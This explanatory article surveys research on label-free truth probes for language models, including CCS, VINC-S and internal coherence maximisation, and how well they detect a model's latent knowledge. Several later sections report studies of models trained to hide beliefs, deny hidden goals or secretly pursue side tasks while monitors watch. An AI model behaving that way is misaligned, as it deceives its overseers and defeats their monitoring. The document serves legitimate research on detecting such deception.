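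In the second test, a false answer matches the character's beliefs, follows the instruction to play the character, and is the answer the model would be more likely to give. Any of these could explain the probes' low scores, so von Klinski and colleagues tested them separately.

One prompt in the test of the character's private belief stated that Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13 but might not say so. Seven of the eight existing probes still ranked true answers above false ones more often than not. In the test of instructions, the correct answer broke a formatting rule, such as a request for square brackets, and the incorrect answer followed it. Seven of the eight probes did worse than chance in this test, and the eighth had the opposite bias throughout.

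This suggests that the character's beliefs were a smaller distraction than compliance with instructions, which is somewhat encouraging for Burns. But compliance was not on Burns's list of likely candidates, and an overseer who checked only for simulated people would have missed it.

The success of the researchers' own probe, in the last row, shows that the assistant's ordinary belief can remain readable while the model plays a character. But the researchers used correct labels and examples designed to separate truth from compliance. Even this probe had the most difficulty with fictional characters, which fits the worry that a model may represent what is true in a story much as it represents what is true in reality.

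*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* also reports that prompting a model to play a character changed its statements but had little effect on its representation of truth. Ordinary fine-tuning on a character's answers had little effect either. But emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general, caused a large, broad shift in that representation. Open Character Training, another way of giving a model a persona, caused a smaller shift that was clearest on the larger model. Further training may therefore change a model's own beliefs.

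*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested detectors on 13 models that had been deliberately trained to have hidden beliefs. Every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. A detector that read the models' written reasoning reached 82% balanced accuracy, partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that showed up there.

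*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures of belief can't distinguish a model that believes something from one that is playing the role of a believer. It suggests that using harmful beliefs would be a slight improvement, since a model might refuse to play a role it represents as harmful.

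## Whether stronger requirements single out truth

Many features besides truth satisfy negation consistency, so researchers have added requirements that truth meets and those features might fail. Some of the resulting methods still train a probe on activations, while others drop the probe and have the language model search for labels that fit together.

### Normalising within clusters

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* normalises each cluster of contrast pairs separately. This removes the effect of an inserted word such as "Banana" only if the pairs are clustered by that word and not by the review's sentiment.

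To make the clusters follow the word, the researchers average the two activations in each pair and cluster the averages. In the earlier derivation, s was +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and b was +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The average of a pair is then

½(φ(x⁺) + φ(x⁻)) = s·v + b·w.

Every term that contains the answer word, including truth, cancels out in the pair average. But s remains, and because s determines the correct answer, the clusters could still follow s. The researchers acknowledge that their method requires pair averages to contain no information related to knowledge. This condition can fail because a film review's sentiment is present in both texts of a pair.

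The method can also miss a feature. If the model stored the product of "Banana" and the answer word but not "Banana" itself, w would be zero. The averages would then not depend on the inserted word, so the clusters couldn't separate examples by it.

The researchers repeated the distractor tests on Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained on 70% of the film reviews and tested on the rest, with these average accuracies:

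| Method | Random words inserted | Alice's opinion inserted |
|---|---|---|
| PCA on differences, ordinary normalisation | 51% | 68% |
| PCA on differences, cluster normalisation | 81% | 69% |
| CCS, ordinary normalisation | 53% | 56% |
| CCS, cluster normalisation | 77% | 77% |
| Probe trained with labels | 94% | 85% |

Clustering clearly helps with random words. The results for Alice's opinion are harder to interpret, because only a few CCS probes on this model followed it even with ordinary normalisation. Most of the low accuracy must therefore have had another cause. PCA hardly improved.

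The researchers also couldn't reproduce the experiment in which Alice misclassifies companies. On three models, CCS was accurate with either kind of normalisation. This weakens the evidence that CCS picks up a character's unstated view and means nobody has shown that clustering removes such a view.

When the researchers varied the prompt on a dataset of true and false claims, CCS reached 66% with the default prompt and 76% with the one about Professor Smith, and clustering changed neither figure by more than a point. They conclude that there was no distracting feature to remove, and that the prompt changed the knowledge feature itself. But a probe trained with labels reached 81% with every prompt, so the default activations contained as much usable information about truth as the others. Another feature may have been more prominent in the default activations, in a form that the clusters didn't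 capture.

Something similar may explain why cluster normalisation did little to reduce the influence of the professor's opinion in the maths problems of Canavan and colleagues. The problems differ in topic, length and other ways that affect their pair averages, and the clusters may have reflected those differences instead of the professor's opinion.

A feature that overlaps with truth causes a further difficulty. Suppose common belief matches the correct answer on 90% of the questions, and "Yes" is the correct answer to half of them and the commonly believed answer to half. Clusters that followed common belief would remove that feature and leave truth with 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 36% of its original variance. Clusters that followed the correct answers would instead remove truth and leave common belief with 36%. Nothing in the clustering step favours the first outcome, and without labels a researcher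 could hardly tell which had occurred.

### The same answer in different words

A true statement normally stays true when someone rewords it. In spring 2023, a team at the research group EleutherAI and elsewhere built this requirement into a method called VINC-S, which stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. It finds the direction *w* of length one that maximises

*w*ᵀ(αA_conf + βA_inv + γA_cons + σA_sup)*w*,

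where researchers choose the four weights α, β, γ and σ. As in the eigenvalue method of Schouten and Bloem, the solution is an eigenvector, so the search needs no random starting point. Each matrix measures one property of the scores along *w*:

- **Confidence** is the variance between questions, after averaging over the wordings of each question.
- **Invariance** is minus the variance between wordings of the same question.
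- **Consistency** is high when the averaged scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts have opposite signs.
- **Supervision** is the separation between true and false texts on any examples that have labels.

To see which features this removes, suppose each question has four wordings, two of which begin with "Are". The activations encode the product of the answer word and whether the wording begins with "Are", with an amplitude of 5. As in the earlier example, truth has an amplitude of 1 and Alice's opinion has an amplitude of 3. Her opinion appears in all four wordings. The table uses a weight of 1 for each unsupervised term and 0 for supervision.

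| Feature | "Yes" scores for the four wordings | Confidence | Consistency | Invariance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Alice's opinion | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 36 |
| Begins with "Are" | 5, 5, −5, −5 | 0 | 0 | −50 | −50 |

The "No" texts have the opposite scores. For truth and opinion, the signs reverse when the answer is "No". PCA on all the differences together would return the "Are" direction, which has a variance of 100. VINC-S eliminates that direction but still ranks Alice's opinion above truth, because rewording a question doesn't change what Alice thinks.

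Researchers who know about a distracting word can vary it between the wordings of each question, so that the invariance term penalises a probe that relies on it. They can't do this for a distraction they haven't noticed, or for one that is part of the question's meaning.

EleutherAI tested VINC-S on the "quirky" models, which answer truthfully when the prompt includes Alice and make errors when it includes Bob. It trained probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on harder ones with Bob. With one of the two prompt formats, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, averaged over all layers. A probe that used only the labelled examples reached 0.63, and an equal mix of variance and negation consistency reached 0.611.

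All the effects were small. Invariance to wording helped slightly at best, and the negation consistency term lowered the average over all layers. In Schouten and Bloem's result, by contrast, consistency helped rank truth above a more prominent feature. EleutherAI calls the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". The test may understate what the method can do, because the probes read activations at the answer word, which was outside the text used to fine-tune the quirky models.

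### Rules for longer statements

CCS checks a statement only against its negation. Truth also obeys rules for "and" and "or", and for longer arguments. Hänni, writing for a team of six, described a general version of this idea, in which researchers list related concepts, write down the relations between them, and search the model for features that satisfy those relations. At the time, the team had run none of the framework's suggested experiments.

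A truth table shows what such rules can do. Let P be "Cats are mammals" and Q be "Spiders are insects". Alice believes both. The last column is for a probe that outputs "Yes" whenever the question mentions cats. CCS would accept this probe.

| Is it true that ...? | Truth | According to Alice | Mentions cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Q | No | Yes | No |
| P and Q | No | Yes | Yes |
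| P but not Q | Yes | No | Yes |
| Q but not P | No | No | Yes |
| Neither P nor Q | No | No | Yes |
| P or Q | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Exactly one of the four combinations in the middle rows must hold. The "cats" probe accepts all four, so it fails this rule. Only "P but not Q" is true, while Alice accepts only "P and Q". Her answer about spiders is wrong, but she reasons correctly from it, so her answers satisfy every rule.

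Two statements, P and Q, produce 16 logically distinct combinations, including one that is always true and one that is always false. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to answer all 16 with "Yes" or "No". Negation consistency leaves 256, and the full rules of logic leave four, one for each way of answering P and Q.

This is a large reduction, but it doesn't restrict the answers to the simple questions. Someone can answer ten unrelated yes-or-no questions in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and each set of answers extends consistently to all the longer statements. The rules therefore can't exclude a wrong answer about spiders, though they do exclude properties that don't carry over from simple statements to compound ones, such as mentioning cats.

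Adding known facts would narrow the list further. A rule that no animal is both an insect and an arachnid would force Alice, who believes spiders are insects, to deny that they are arachnids, but she could do so and remain coherent. Only a fact that contradicts one of her beliefs would exclude her, and such a fact amounts to a label.

Real people are less coherent than this Alice. They sometimes accept two claims but deny what follows from them, so a long enough list of rules might exclude a feature that copies their opinions exactly. A feature that represented those opinions with the contradictions resolved would still satisfy the rules.

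Strict consistency requirements could also exclude the model's own beliefs, because those may be inconsistent. For example, a model might work out 22 + 59 correctly and get 59 + 22 wrong. In a post about their experiments, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out that producing even approximately coherent probabilities can take enormous computation. They doubt that an advanced system would have a mostly coherent picture of the world.

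Experiments on compound statements remain limited. Bashkansky and colleagues used conjunctions to decide which side of a probe means "true", which is a smaller task than choosing between features. *CCS on compound sentences* also reports that probes transfer poorly between simple and compound sentences. This is a problem because a logical rule is useful only if the probe works on every sentence the rule connects.

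### Opposite statements about sensitive topics

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, checked CCS on pairs of statements with opposing meanings. One statement in each pair was safe and the other harmful, such as "Feminists advocate equality" and a claim that feminists hate men. Adding "Yes" and "No" to each gives four texts. An ordinary CCS probe gives each text a probability, and the researchers calculate a contradiction index:

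CI = p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No).

The index is low when the probe accepts one statement and rejects the other. They illustrate it with imagined values:

| Pattern | Safe, Yes | Safe, No | Harmful, Yes | Harmful, No | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| Accepts only the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
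| Accepts both | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.74 |

The index detects the contradictory pattern, but its value is almost the same for a coherent prejudice and for the rejection of that prejudice. A second measure, which compares "Yes" to one statement with "No" to the other, is also near zero for both. Sadiekh and colleagues intended the measures to evaluate a probe's consistency and don't claim to have improved the search itself.

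The experiments covered 16 models and included a control that replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". On the larger models, this replacement changed the contradiction index by 0.32 on average, whereas the difference between direct negations and freer rephrasings was only 0.07. The measure therefore responds to the meaning of "not", not just to an extra word. But "not" reverses whether a statement is socially acceptable as well as whether it is true, so a probe for acceptability would pass the same control.

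### Labels that predict each other

Internal coherence maximisation (ICM), the label-free method Wen and colleagues used in their blog-author experiment, searches for a set of labels in which the language model can predict each label from the others, rather than for a direction in the activations.

Let D be a set of examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ. The mutual predictability of the labels is

P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples).

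To calculate one term, the researchers put the other examples and their labels into the prompt, add xᵢ, and take the log of the probability the model gives to yᵢ. The sum is close to zero when the labels follow a concept the model recognises, because the probabilities are then high. With random labels, each probability is about 0.5, so each term is about log 0.5 = −0.69.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with claims about which of two actions is more harmless. Marking "honesty is more harmless than lying" as true makes it easier to predict that "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" is also true. Reversing both labels would also be consistent, but would conflict with what the model associates with the word "harmless". ICM can therefore distinguish "true" from "false", which the CCS loss cannot do.

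Labelling everything "True" can also make each label easy to predict. To prevent this, ICM counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other, I(D), and maximises

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D),

with α usually between 20 and 50. The logical constraints are simple. Two different answers to a maths problem can't both be correct, and if response A is better than B, then B isn't better than A.

Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

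1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Choose another example, with a strong preference for unlabelled ones that share a constraint with the examples already labelled, and give it the label the model finds most likely.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, compare the consistent options for the two examples and keep the one with the highest U.
4. Keep the change if it raises U. Otherwise, keep it with probability e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in U.

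The search can return to an example later and correct its label. The temperature T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. The search has an 82% chance of keeping a change that lowers U by 2 at the start, but only about a 21% chance after 1,000 steps, when T is about 1.3. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor set of labels.

### How well the labels work

Wen and colleagues used the labels to fine-tune Llama models and compared the results with those from other sources of labels.

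| Source of training labels | Maths solutions (GSM8K) | Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Better response (Alpaca) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's correct answers | 78.1% | 92.0% | – |
| Human annotators | – | – | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |

On Alpaca, the test answers were the majority view of four people, while each human training label came from one person. The result therefore shows that ICM predicts a group's judgement better than training on individual judgements does, but not that ICM finds something the group missed.

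In another test, Wen and colleagues added random errors to the correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's. Models prompted with these labels did worse than models prompted with ICM's. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes also follow a pattern, which would make them harder to notice than random ones.

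The researchers also designed a task that they expected ICM to fail. The "better" poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. No label-free method could have detected this preference, but the result shows that ICM finds what the model associates with the wording of the task, regardless of what the researcher intended.

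The opposite case, in which a wrong concept is easy to predict, matters more for detecting truth. Suppose 100 maths problems each include a professor's answer. The model gives each label a probability of 80% when the labels track correctness and 99% when they track agreement with the professor. Mutual predictability is then 100 × log 0.8 = −22.3 for correctness and 100 × log 0.99 = −1.0 for agreement. Agreement also satisfies the logical constraint, because the professor gives only one answer per problem, so the method selects it over correctness.

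Predictability therefore plays much the same role in ICM as prominence does in CCS. The logical constraints mostly keep ICM from giving every example the same label. Without them, it almost always did so on Alpaca, while on TruthfulQA its results were only moderately worse. Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the main reason for ICM's success.

### Simpler methods with similar results

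Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested the parts of ICM separately on the same datasets to find out which ones matter (*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, 2026). They started with random labels in the prompt and with bootstrapping, in which the model labels its own examples over several rounds. Another version of bootstrapping also makes the predictions consistent after each round, for example by accepting only the maths answer the model rates highest.

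The researchers compared a model without labelled examples to one with correct labels and measured how much of the gap between them each method closed. The ranges cover results across the datasets.

| Method | Gap closed by prompting | Gap closed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistent labels | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so much of the gain must come from showing the model what kind of task it is doing. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy within a percentage point of prompting with correct labels. On the maths solutions, accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels and reached about 68% with correct ones. Two rounds of bootstrapping closed most of that difference.

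The gains also depended on the amount of data. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by about 10 percentage points. The simple methods improved less or not at all, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that longer training with correct labels teaches the model something new, whereas label-free methods mainly draw out what it can already do.

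They also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA results. The consistency rule grouped the answers to each question by their true labels. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers to a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government. The rule required the model to label all four true or all four false, so if the model recognised one as wrong, it had to label the other three false too. Some information from the answer key therefore leaked into a method that was supposed to use none. However, Wen and colleagues' own test without the rule suggests that the leak explains only part of the accuracy.

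In attempts to reproduce ICM with the published code and the original experiments' settings, the accuracy of the labels on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop the search. Other researchers reported similar problems.

Shrivastava and colleagues also built a probe that uses a version of mutual predictability in place of the CCS loss. It did about as well as CCS on ordinary datasets. They explain that, for a probe, mutual predictability rewards a wide separation between two groups, as the confidence term in CCS does. Applying this new requirement to activations therefore brought back the preference for features that separate the data clearly.

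They see no strong reason to expect these methods to extract knowledge beyond human ability, because wrong human beliefs can also be prominent and consistent. Canavan and colleagues later found that bootstrapped prompting followed political leaning, which supports this concern.

### Why coherent errors survive

All these requirements concern how answers relate to each other, whether they are answers to a statement and its negation, two wordings of a question, or several examples of a task. They rule out features that lack the structure of a belief, such as the first word of a question. A mistaken but coherent set of beliefs has this structure too. The laws of logic hold in every possible world, including the one Alice thinks she lives in, so we can't use them to tell which world is real.

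Choosing between the coherent candidates requires another criterion. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of how ICM, bootstrapping and debate between models make this choice. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours under the pretrained model. A more likely set of answers can be described in fewer bits. For example, a set with probability 1/1,024 takes 10 bits, and one with probability 1/16 takes four. According to the theory, these methods favour the set with the shorter description.

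According to the theory, this improves a model when the pretrained model approximates the process that generated the data well. That gives some reason to expect improvement on tasks where the model has learned the right concept and only needs to apply it consistently, but less reason on questions where people are systematically wrong. If the training text repeats the same misconceptions, the pretrained model may give the mistaken set of answers a higher joint likelihood than the correct one.

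Farquhar and colleagues expect the same difficulty with any property that all knowledge shares. To separate a model's beliefs from those of an agent it simulates, a search would need a property that only the model's own knowledge has. They could not think of one, but they find it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently from that of simulated agents, and they say that evidence of this would substantially change their minds. Without such evidence, they see about a 70% chance that label-free consistency methods won't directly help with alignment.

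## What consistency is worth as a detection test

One proposed use of a consistent direction is to detect answers that contradict a model's latent knowledge. A detector would compare each answer with a probe's output on the model's activations and flag any disagreement. Farquhar's team spent much of their time with CCS trying to build such a detector for deception. It would need no answer key, so it could cover questions that nobody can check, but it would work only if the probe tracked the model's latent knowledge.

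### Zero loss and no flags

Suppose a supervisor has an opinion on 100 yes-or-no questions and is wrong about 5 of them. Suppose also that the model's activations contain one direction for truth and another for the supervisor's belief. Both directions give clearly opposite values for the two statements in every contrast pair, so a probe along either one can bring the CCS loss as close to zero as we like.

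| The model's answers follow | The search returns truth | The search returns the supervisor's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | No flags | 5 flags, all false alarms |
| The supervisor's belief | 5 flags, all correct | No flags |

A model trained on the supervisor's labels may well repeat the supervisor's beliefs. If the search also returns those beliefs, the model gives five wrong answers, but the loss is near zero and the detector flags nothing. The loss and the detector's output would be the same for an honest model with a perfect truth probe.

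Checking the probe against the supervisor's labels makes things worse. The belief probe agrees with all 100 labels and the truth probe with only 95, so anyone who kept the probe that best matched the labels would keep the wrong one. Spot checks help only a little. Even if an expert could settle any question with certainty, a random sample of ten questions would have only a 42% chance of including any of the five on which the probes disagree.

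Features that nearly coincide with truth are more dangerous than irrelevant ones, which would be much easier to notice. If the probe detected whether the question begins with "Are", for example, it might disagree with the model on about 50 questions, and few people would take that as evidence of 50 lies.

A truth probe also has to be accurate to be useful. Suppose the model repeats the supervisor's five errors and the probe is right 90% of the time, both when the model is right and when it is wrong. On average, the probe flags 4.5 of the five wrong answers and 9.5 of the 95 right ones, so about a third of the flagged answers are wrong. At 71% accuracy, the average for CCS in the original experiments, it would flag about 31 answers, of which three or four would be wrong.

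Canavan and colleagues warn that label-free methods can fail silently in this way. Their example is a detector for AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Nobody has correct labels for such cases, so people might discover the detector's flaws only after a catastrophic failure.

### What each reading supports

| Reading | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
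| A flag | The answer and the probe's feature differ on this question | Which of them is wrong |
| No flag | They agree | Whether both are wrong |
| Low loss on a small training set | Very little, since a linear probe can fit almost any labelling | Whether the probe has found a feature at all |
| Low loss on new questions | The probe reads a real feature that flips within each pair | Which feature it is |
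| High loss on new questions | The outputs are inconsistent, unconfident or both | Whether the probe's answers are accurate |

A probe with a high loss can still be accurate. One probe that Fry and colleagues trained was 98% accurate although its outputs clustered around 0.5. The last row matters because people would naturally discard a probe like this.

Low loss doesn't separate truth from the supervisor's belief, because evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. If a truth probe and a belief probe would each reach a low loss 99% of the time, odds of one to one before the test are still one to one after it.

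If a probe marks both a statement and its negation as true, we know that one of the two verdicts is wrong, even without an answer key. If this happens in 12 of 100 pairs, at least 12 of the 200 verdicts are wrong. The actual number can be higher, as the belief probe shows. Its verdicts never contradict each other, so the minimum is zero, but ten of them are wrong, two for each of the five questions.

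### Whether a truth direction has to be consistent

The "Banana" and Alice experiments show that consistency is not sufficient for truth. It could still be necessary, in which case researchers could safely rule out any direction that failed the test.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found evidence that sufficiently large language models represent the truth of simple statements linearly. But a direction found on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" may not separate true from false statements that contain "not".

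Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested this on eight Llama models. They trained four kinds of probe on ordinary statements about a topic, such as cities or inventors, then applied them to negated versions of those statements, which changed only the wording and not the underlying facts.

| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
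| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

The criterion for success was lenient, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted. The four kinds of probe gave nearly the same results from the chat version of Llama-2-13B onwards, so Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to the language models. They disagree with Levinstein and Herrmann, who had attributed them to the probing methods.

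The training data could also explain the failure on negated statements. A probe trained only on statements without "not" may learn an XOR of truth and negation, which ranks negated statements backwards, even if the model also has a direction that separates true from false for both kinds. But for Llama-2-7B, true and false statements were hardly separated at any layer on five of the six topics, which fits the explanation that the problem is in the model itself.

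Requiring negation consistency seems reasonable for a strong model but risky for a weak one, because it could exclude the only usable signal. The evidence for this is indirect, since the statements in a CCS pair differ in the answer word, not in whether they contain "not".

Farquhar's team raised the difficulty of computing coherent probabilities as an objection, and that difficulty also bears on whether consistency is necessary. Suppose a system has a general model of how 100 yes-or-no claims depend on each other. To find the probability of one claim, it may have to add up the probabilities of all 2⁹⁹ (about 6 × 10²⁹) combinations in which that claim is true. Some models allow shortcuts, but the general problem is NP-hard even for approximate answers, which means no known fast method works in every case.

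This is a strong argument against demanding full coherence. It is weaker against negation consistency alone, because a system that has worked out a probability of 0.7 for a claim only has to subtract that from 1 to get 0.3 for its negation. But a language model processes the two texts of a contrast pair separately and has to reach each probability independently, so it can still contradict itself.

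### Models that err only for Bob

The best controlled test of such detectors uses the "quirky" models of Mallen and colleagues, which make errors only when the prompt names Bob instead of Alice. The researchers fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets. They designed plausible errors, such as taking a state's most populous city to be its capital, or judging whether one sentence contradicts another by checking for words like "no" and "never".

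They also ranked the questions by difficulty, for instance by the size of the smaller number in an addition problem. The main experiment trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates an overseer who can check only easy answers and wants to know about hard ones that the model gets wrong on purpose.

The score is the share of a gap in AUROC that a probe recovers:

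gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor averages 0.53 and comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers. The ceiling averages 0.87 and comes from a probe trained on correct labels with Alice in the prompt. The AUROC values in the table follow from these averages.

| Method, using contrast pairs | Training questions | Gap recovered | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, with labels | Alice's easy ones | 75% | 0.79 |
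| Difference between the averages of true and false texts, with labels | Alice's easy ones | 72% | 0.77 |
| CCS | Alice's easy ones | 54% | 0.71 |
| PCA on differences | Alice's easy ones | 54% | 0.71 |
| PCA on differences | All | 36% | 0.65 |
| CCS | All | 15% | 0.58 |

CCS transferred from easy questions to hard ones and from Alice to Bob, but less well than the probes trained with labels. More seriously, the bottom row shows that including the hard questions in the training data removed most of what CCS had recovered. A label-free method should benefit from including them, as Collin Burns had suggested for questions no human can answer.

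Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS and PCA gain nothing directly from being unsupervised. This may be because both methods find whichever feature is most prominent. On Alice's easy questions, the model's output matches the right answer. Once the training data include Bob, the output is often wrong, so agreement with the output becomes a separate feature from correctness, and it also flips within each pair.

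CCS was also sensitive to how the questions were worded. With Mistral 7B, it recovered 67% of the gap when every question in a dataset followed the same template, but none when the researchers mixed ten or more templates. Logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83% under the same change.

CCS had one advantage, which was that a probe that did well on Alice's easy questions nearly always did well on Bob's prompts too. Probes trained with labels were less predictable, because some of those from later layers followed the model's output and so gave Bob's wrong answers. An overseer who tested probes on a few labelled easy questions could therefore trust a CCS probe that passed more than a label-trained one, although fewer CCS probes would pass.

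### Looking for unusual activations

Mallen and colleagues also tried a detector that checks whether the combined scores of the probes at every layer for one question are unusual compared with those for Alice's easy questions. It doesn't report an answer to the question. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is the number of standard deviations between a point and the average, adjusted for correlations between the scores.

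Suppose a middle and a late layer normally give similar scores, with a correlation of 0.95, and each score is one standard deviation from its average. If both are high, the distance is √(2/1.95), or about 1. If the middle layer's score is high and the late layer's is low, the distance is √(2/0.05), or about 6.3, because the mismatch is unusual even though neither score is unusual on its own. Bob's prompts could produce such a mismatch, because the middle layers tend to keep the right answer while some later layers follow the output.

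The detector had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's, and its training data included no hard questions from either. Its average AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.95 with supervised probes, 0.90 with CCS and 0.91 with PCA. The label-free versions don't require identifying which end of a probe's scale means "true", because reversing a probe's sign leaves the distance unchanged.

The results suggest that the detector responds to more than the name Bob, since it was weakest on three datasets where the models had barely learned to behave differently for the two names. If it responded only to the name, it should have done as well on those datasets as on the rest.

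The detection test still needs a set of examples on which the overseer trusts the model. If the model repeats the supervisor's errors throughout that set, those errors count as normal.

### Why a planted error is easier to find

The quirky models are a fair test of whether a probe can disagree with a model's output, but they make the task easier. One word marks every prompt the model will answer incorrectly, and the researchers know which word it is. Fine-tuning on Alice's correct answers may also have made truth unusually prominent.

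Most importantly, the labels for Alice's questions were correct. The 100-question example is difficult because its labels contain the errors the probe should reveal. Bob's errors never appear in the supervised probes' training labels, so training doesn't push those probes to learn them. A closer test would put a few of Bob's errors among Alice's labels and check whether the probe still classifies those questions correctly.

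Researchers also can't score a detector on errors they don't know about. Mallen and colleagues could choose a better layer, template or method because they knew what Bob would get wrong.

### Rewarding a student for disagreeing

In OpenAI's experiments with a weak supervisor and a stronger student, the supervisor's errors appear in the training labels. Burns and colleagues dealt with this by adding a confidence term to the student's training, much like the one in CCS.

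Let f be the student's probability that the answer is "Yes" and w the supervisor's. Let f̂ be the student's own answer rounded to 1 or 0, depending on whether f is above a threshold. Using the terms as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) defines them, the loss is

L = (1 − α)·CE(f, w) + α·CE(f, f̂),

where CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for the mismatch between a prediction and a target, and α sets the weight of the student's own answer. Because this penalty is linear in the target, the loss is equivalent to training on a single blended label, (1 − α)w + αf̂.

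With α = 0.4, a student that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 has f̂ = 1. If the supervisor gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3, the blended label is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.58, and training leaves the student's answer at "Yes". If the supervisor gives it 0.1, the label is 0.46, which pulls the student towards "No". The student can therefore keep its answer more easily when the supervisor disagrees with low confidence than with high confidence.

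The confidence term raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and the strongest student. Students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. In a few settings, a student's answers matched the correct answers more often than they matched its training labels.

The term helped little or made results worse when the student was only slightly stronger than its supervisor. In a later test on GPT-2 models, *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports only a slight improvement with α set to 0.2.

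Both this term and the one in CCS reward a model for being confident, whether or not it is right, so they favour distinctions that the model already represents clearly. The weak labels also specify the task and which answer counts as "Yes", which CCS does not. But if a student has already learned to predict the supervisor's belief on all 100 questions, its rounded answers match the supervisor's, and the confidence term only makes it more confident in the five errors.

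Larger students in these experiments copied fewer errors than smaller ones. This is encouraging, but human errors may be easier to copy than a small model's. Burns and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can reliably estimate a student's error rate without labels.

### What labels buy

Probes trained with labels have improved a great deal. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model itself believes to be false. Their dataset contains 163,016 transcripts, and in most of them the text is enough to determine the label, as when a tool returns one result and the assistant reports another.

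The method still uses contrast pairs. After the model's reply, the researchers insert a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". As in CCS, the comparison reduces the influence of whatever the two texts share, but here the labels determine which of the remaining features the probe learns.

In one test, AI agents carried out an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a second one. The best probe separated the secret steps from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.987, versus 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read the agents' actions as text. Accuracy was still rising when the researchers ran out of training data.

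They then tested lies that nobody could recognise from the transcript alone:

- **Hints:** The researchers kept only multiple-choice questions on which a model gave the same answer ten times out of ten, then used a hint to make it switch. For all but the smaller models, the best probes detected the switched answers almost perfectly.
- **Censored topics:** On politically sensitive questions, all four kinds of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 at detecting false answers from Chinese models, except on the smallest model.
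- **Hidden goals:** For eight models trained to pursue a goal and deny it, the AUROC was above 0.9 on five, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the last.

The test with hints comes closest to the proposed use of CCS, since it detects answers that differ from what the model otherwise says. It also uses consistency differently, because it treats the ten identical answers, before any probe is applied, as evidence of what the model believes.

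Labels didn't always add much. On the hidden goals, the researchers also measured how likely the model was to admit the lie when asked, which requires no trained probe. This measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for their most flexible probe.

Detection can also depend heavily on the model's current persona. One model secretly promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only to enterprise customers. Its probe detected 94% of the false denials to those customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users, with a false-alarm rate of 2% in both cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona for free users may not "believe" it has the goal.

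People can label only the falsehoods they recognise, so the probe has to generalise to the others. Success on censored topics is good evidence that it generalises to lies that look different. It is weaker evidence about questions that no human can answer, because somebody knew the right answer in every one of these tests. Canavan's team also found that a probe trained on number comparisons followed political leaning more than fact.

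The probe is also limited by what the model believes. If the model believes the supervisor's five misconceptions, a perfect lie detector should not flag them.

False alarms add a practical limit. At a rate of 1%, a million harmless steps produce 10,000 alarms.

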